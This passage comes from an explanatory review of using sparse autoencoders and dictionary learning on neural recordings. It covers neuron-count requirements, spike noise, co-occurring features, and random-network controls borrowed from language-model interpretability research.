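Predicting voxels cannot settle whether neurons are polysemantic. If a voxel contains two neurons with the responses f₁ and f₂, their sum is f₁ + f₂. If both neurons instead respond with (f₁ + f₂)/2, the sum is the same, so a regression would select the same two latents with the same weights, even though each neuron now mixes both features. Lepori and colleagues found that the language model's most general features predicted voxels best, and acknowledge that this might be because each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

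*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* combines the direct and predictive approaches. It fits one dictionary jointly to brain responses and a language model, then labels each feature as shared or specific to one of them. This could identify brain features that the language model lacks and that a dictionary trained only on that model would miss.

### How many neurons are enough

Fitting a dictionary directly to neurons requires several assumptions. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) explains that recovering hidden variables from observations is impossible in general without such assumptions, and that researchers nearly always assume a sparse, linear mixture. If variables a and b interact nonlinearly within neurons, a dictionary may need a third latent for the combination ab. The SAE's output doesn't show whether that latent is a separate feature or the product of nonlinear mixing.

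If the mixture is sparse and linear, and the dictionary is already known, recovering the features takes far fewer neurons than there are features. Liu and colleagues' rule of roughly k ln(d/k) neurons is a standard result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With k = 10 active features out of d = 10,000 possible ones, the rule gives 10 × ln(1,000), or about 69 neurons. It leaves out a constant factor, so a few hundred neurons would be a safer target. With 100 active features, the rule gives about 460. Shi and colleagues note that the result applies to decoders that search for a sparse solution. A single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a number of neurons nearly proportional to k².

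Many experiments already record several hundred neurons, but the rule assumes that each feature affects many of them. Suppose a feature drives only 0.23 percent of cells, the most likely figure from the concept-cell recordings. A random sample of 69 cells would then have about an 85 percent chance (0.9977⁶⁹) of including none that respond to the feature, in which case no algorithm could recover it from the recording.

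Recording only some of an area's neurons can also make orthogonal directions appear to overlap, so a successful dictionary with more latents than *recorded* neurons doesn't show that the area has more features than neurons.

The same rule can be applied roughly to the regressions in Lepori and colleagues' study, where the measurements are sentences rather than neurons. For selecting 18 latents from 32,000, it gives 18 × ln(32,000/18), or about 135 sentences, before allowing for the constant and for noise. With only 200 sentences, a voxel's responses probably don't determine exactly which latents matter. Finding the same latents in eight people makes noise a less likely explanation, but all eight heard the same sentences, so accidental correlations between latents could have affected everyone's results in the same way. The researchers did confirm the broader difference between frontal and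 temporal regions with other people and other texts.

### Hours of recording and noisy spikes

The dictionary isn't known in advance, so an SAE also needs enough data to learn it. Two hours of recording in 50-millisecond bins gives 144,000 activity vectors.

| Source of activations | Training vectors |
|---|---|
| One-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues (2023) | 8 billion |
| Language models of Guo and colleagues | 500 million |
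| BrainLM | 499,000 |
| Two hours of recording in 50 ms bins | 144,000 |

Collecting the same 8 billion vectors' worth of data from a brain would take almost 13 years of continuous recording. A smaller dictionary needs less data, and Heap and colleagues obtained similar results with 100 million and one billion tokens, so 8 billion vectors aren't strictly necessary. The main problem is rare features. A feature present in 0.01 percent of bins would appear about 14 times in two hours, compared with 800,000 times in 8 billion vectors. Because consecutive bins are similar, those 14 appearances might all come from one event lasting less than a second.

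Spikes are much noisier than activations. Suppose a feature is present half the time, and a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second when it is absent and 10 when it is present. Suppose also that the variance of the spike count equals its mean in each case. A 50 ms bin then contains an average of 0.25 spikes without the feature and 0.5 with it. The feature accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in the counts, and the rest is noise. An SAE that reconstructed 90 percent of this variance would mostly be reproducing noise, although the same score would be a success on a language model.

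Longer bins help, but they leave fewer vectors and blur brief events. With 500 ms bins, the feature accounts for 29 percent of the variance, but two hours of recording provides only 14,400 bins. Combining many neurons that share a feature also reduces the noise. So does using a model suited to spike counts, which is one of DUNL's advantages. Researchers can test whether the SAE is reproducing noise by leaving some neurons out of its input and predicting their activity from the latents, because noise that is independent between neurons can't improve those predictions.

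### Features that always occur together

More data doesn't help if two features never occur apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If f₁ always equals f₂, their contribution to the activity is

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + w₂)

so the data only reveal the sum of the two directions. For example, if a mouse licks whenever it receives a drop of water and never otherwise, a dictionary will probably have one latent for both. Someone who labels it "reward" might be describing a signal for tongue movement.

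In internet text, most features that usually occur together sometimes occur apart, whereas in a laboratory task they may never do so. Many tasks also give every variable a value on every trial, so the features aren't sparse. Letting animals behave freely provides more variety but gives the researcher less control over what happens and when. A few deliberate exceptions, such as occasional trials without the expected water, may help more than many extra hours of the same task. Similarly, SCA can only separate processes that sometimes occur at different times in the experiment.

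### Dictionaries for random networks

Even a dictionary with readable latents may reveal little about what a network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on untrained models, and on models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that latent.

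In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and reconstruction quality was often similar. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, which removed any consistent relationship between the text and the activations. In smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage, which fits the earlier one-layer experiment by Bricken and colleagues, where latents from a network with shuffled weights were harder to interpret.

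Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random networks largely preserve this sparsity, or perhaps add to it. A latent that responds to one word is easy to explain, but it is also easy to get from an untrained network. Trained and random networks did differ on one further measure, the range of tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as we would expect if those latents responded to more abstract properties, while in random models latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

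Another control keeps the trained network but restricts what the dictionary can learn. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several measures. High scores can therefore arise even when the network or the dictionary has learned little.

SAEs can still be useful despite both controls, and interventions on latents can still show that a direction affects a network's output. But neuroscientists rely on measures close to the ones that fail these controls, namely good reconstruction and latents that are easy to label. A similar result appeared earlier in the 2023 search for superposition in brains, where directions were easier to interpret than neurons even in untrained networks.

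### A matching control for brain data

Nobody can randomise the synapses of a mouse's brain and repeat the recording, so the closest substitute is a simulation. Researchers could show an untrained network the same images, give it the animal's recorded movements as extra inputs, and select as many units as there were recorded neurons. They could then scale each unit's activity to match a real neuron's firing rate, add realistic spike noise and fit the same kind of SAE. If its latents were as easy to label as those from the brain, the labels would reflect the images and movements more than the brain's code.

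A common alternative is to shift each neuron's activity in time by a different amount, which keeps each neuron's firing pattern but destroys the relationships between neurons. Much like using random vectors for Pythia's tokens, this test is too easy on its own, because any population that responds to shared stimuli should pass it.

The control also has to match the claim. To test whether an SAE has separated mixed neurons, researchers should apply it to simulated neurons that each respond to one feature with realistic noise, because averaging alone can make latents look clearer than noisy neurons. To test for superposition, they should simulate neurons with orthogonal feature directions and sample the same share of them as the experiment recorded. Fitting each dictionary from several random seeds would also be worthwhile, since even language-model dictionaries differ between seeds.

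A suitable control for POYO+ is to train an SAE on the same transformer with random weights and repeat the ablation. For the language studies, it is to train an SAE on an untrained language model. Lepori and colleagues' predictions were better than those from mismatched language-model features, so the latents carry information relevant to the brain responses. Guo and colleagues found that semantic latents predict better than random sets of other latents from the same trained model. Neither comparison measures how much of the prediction depends on the model's training.

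Researchers could adapt the test with token variety to brain recordings by checking whether a latent follows a property across stimuli that look or sound different. They could fit a dictionary to recordings made while a patient views photographs, keep it fixed, and then present written and spoken names. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to respond similarly to a photograph of a person and the sound of that person's name, so a latent that did so would be hard to attribute to the stimuli or the fitting method.
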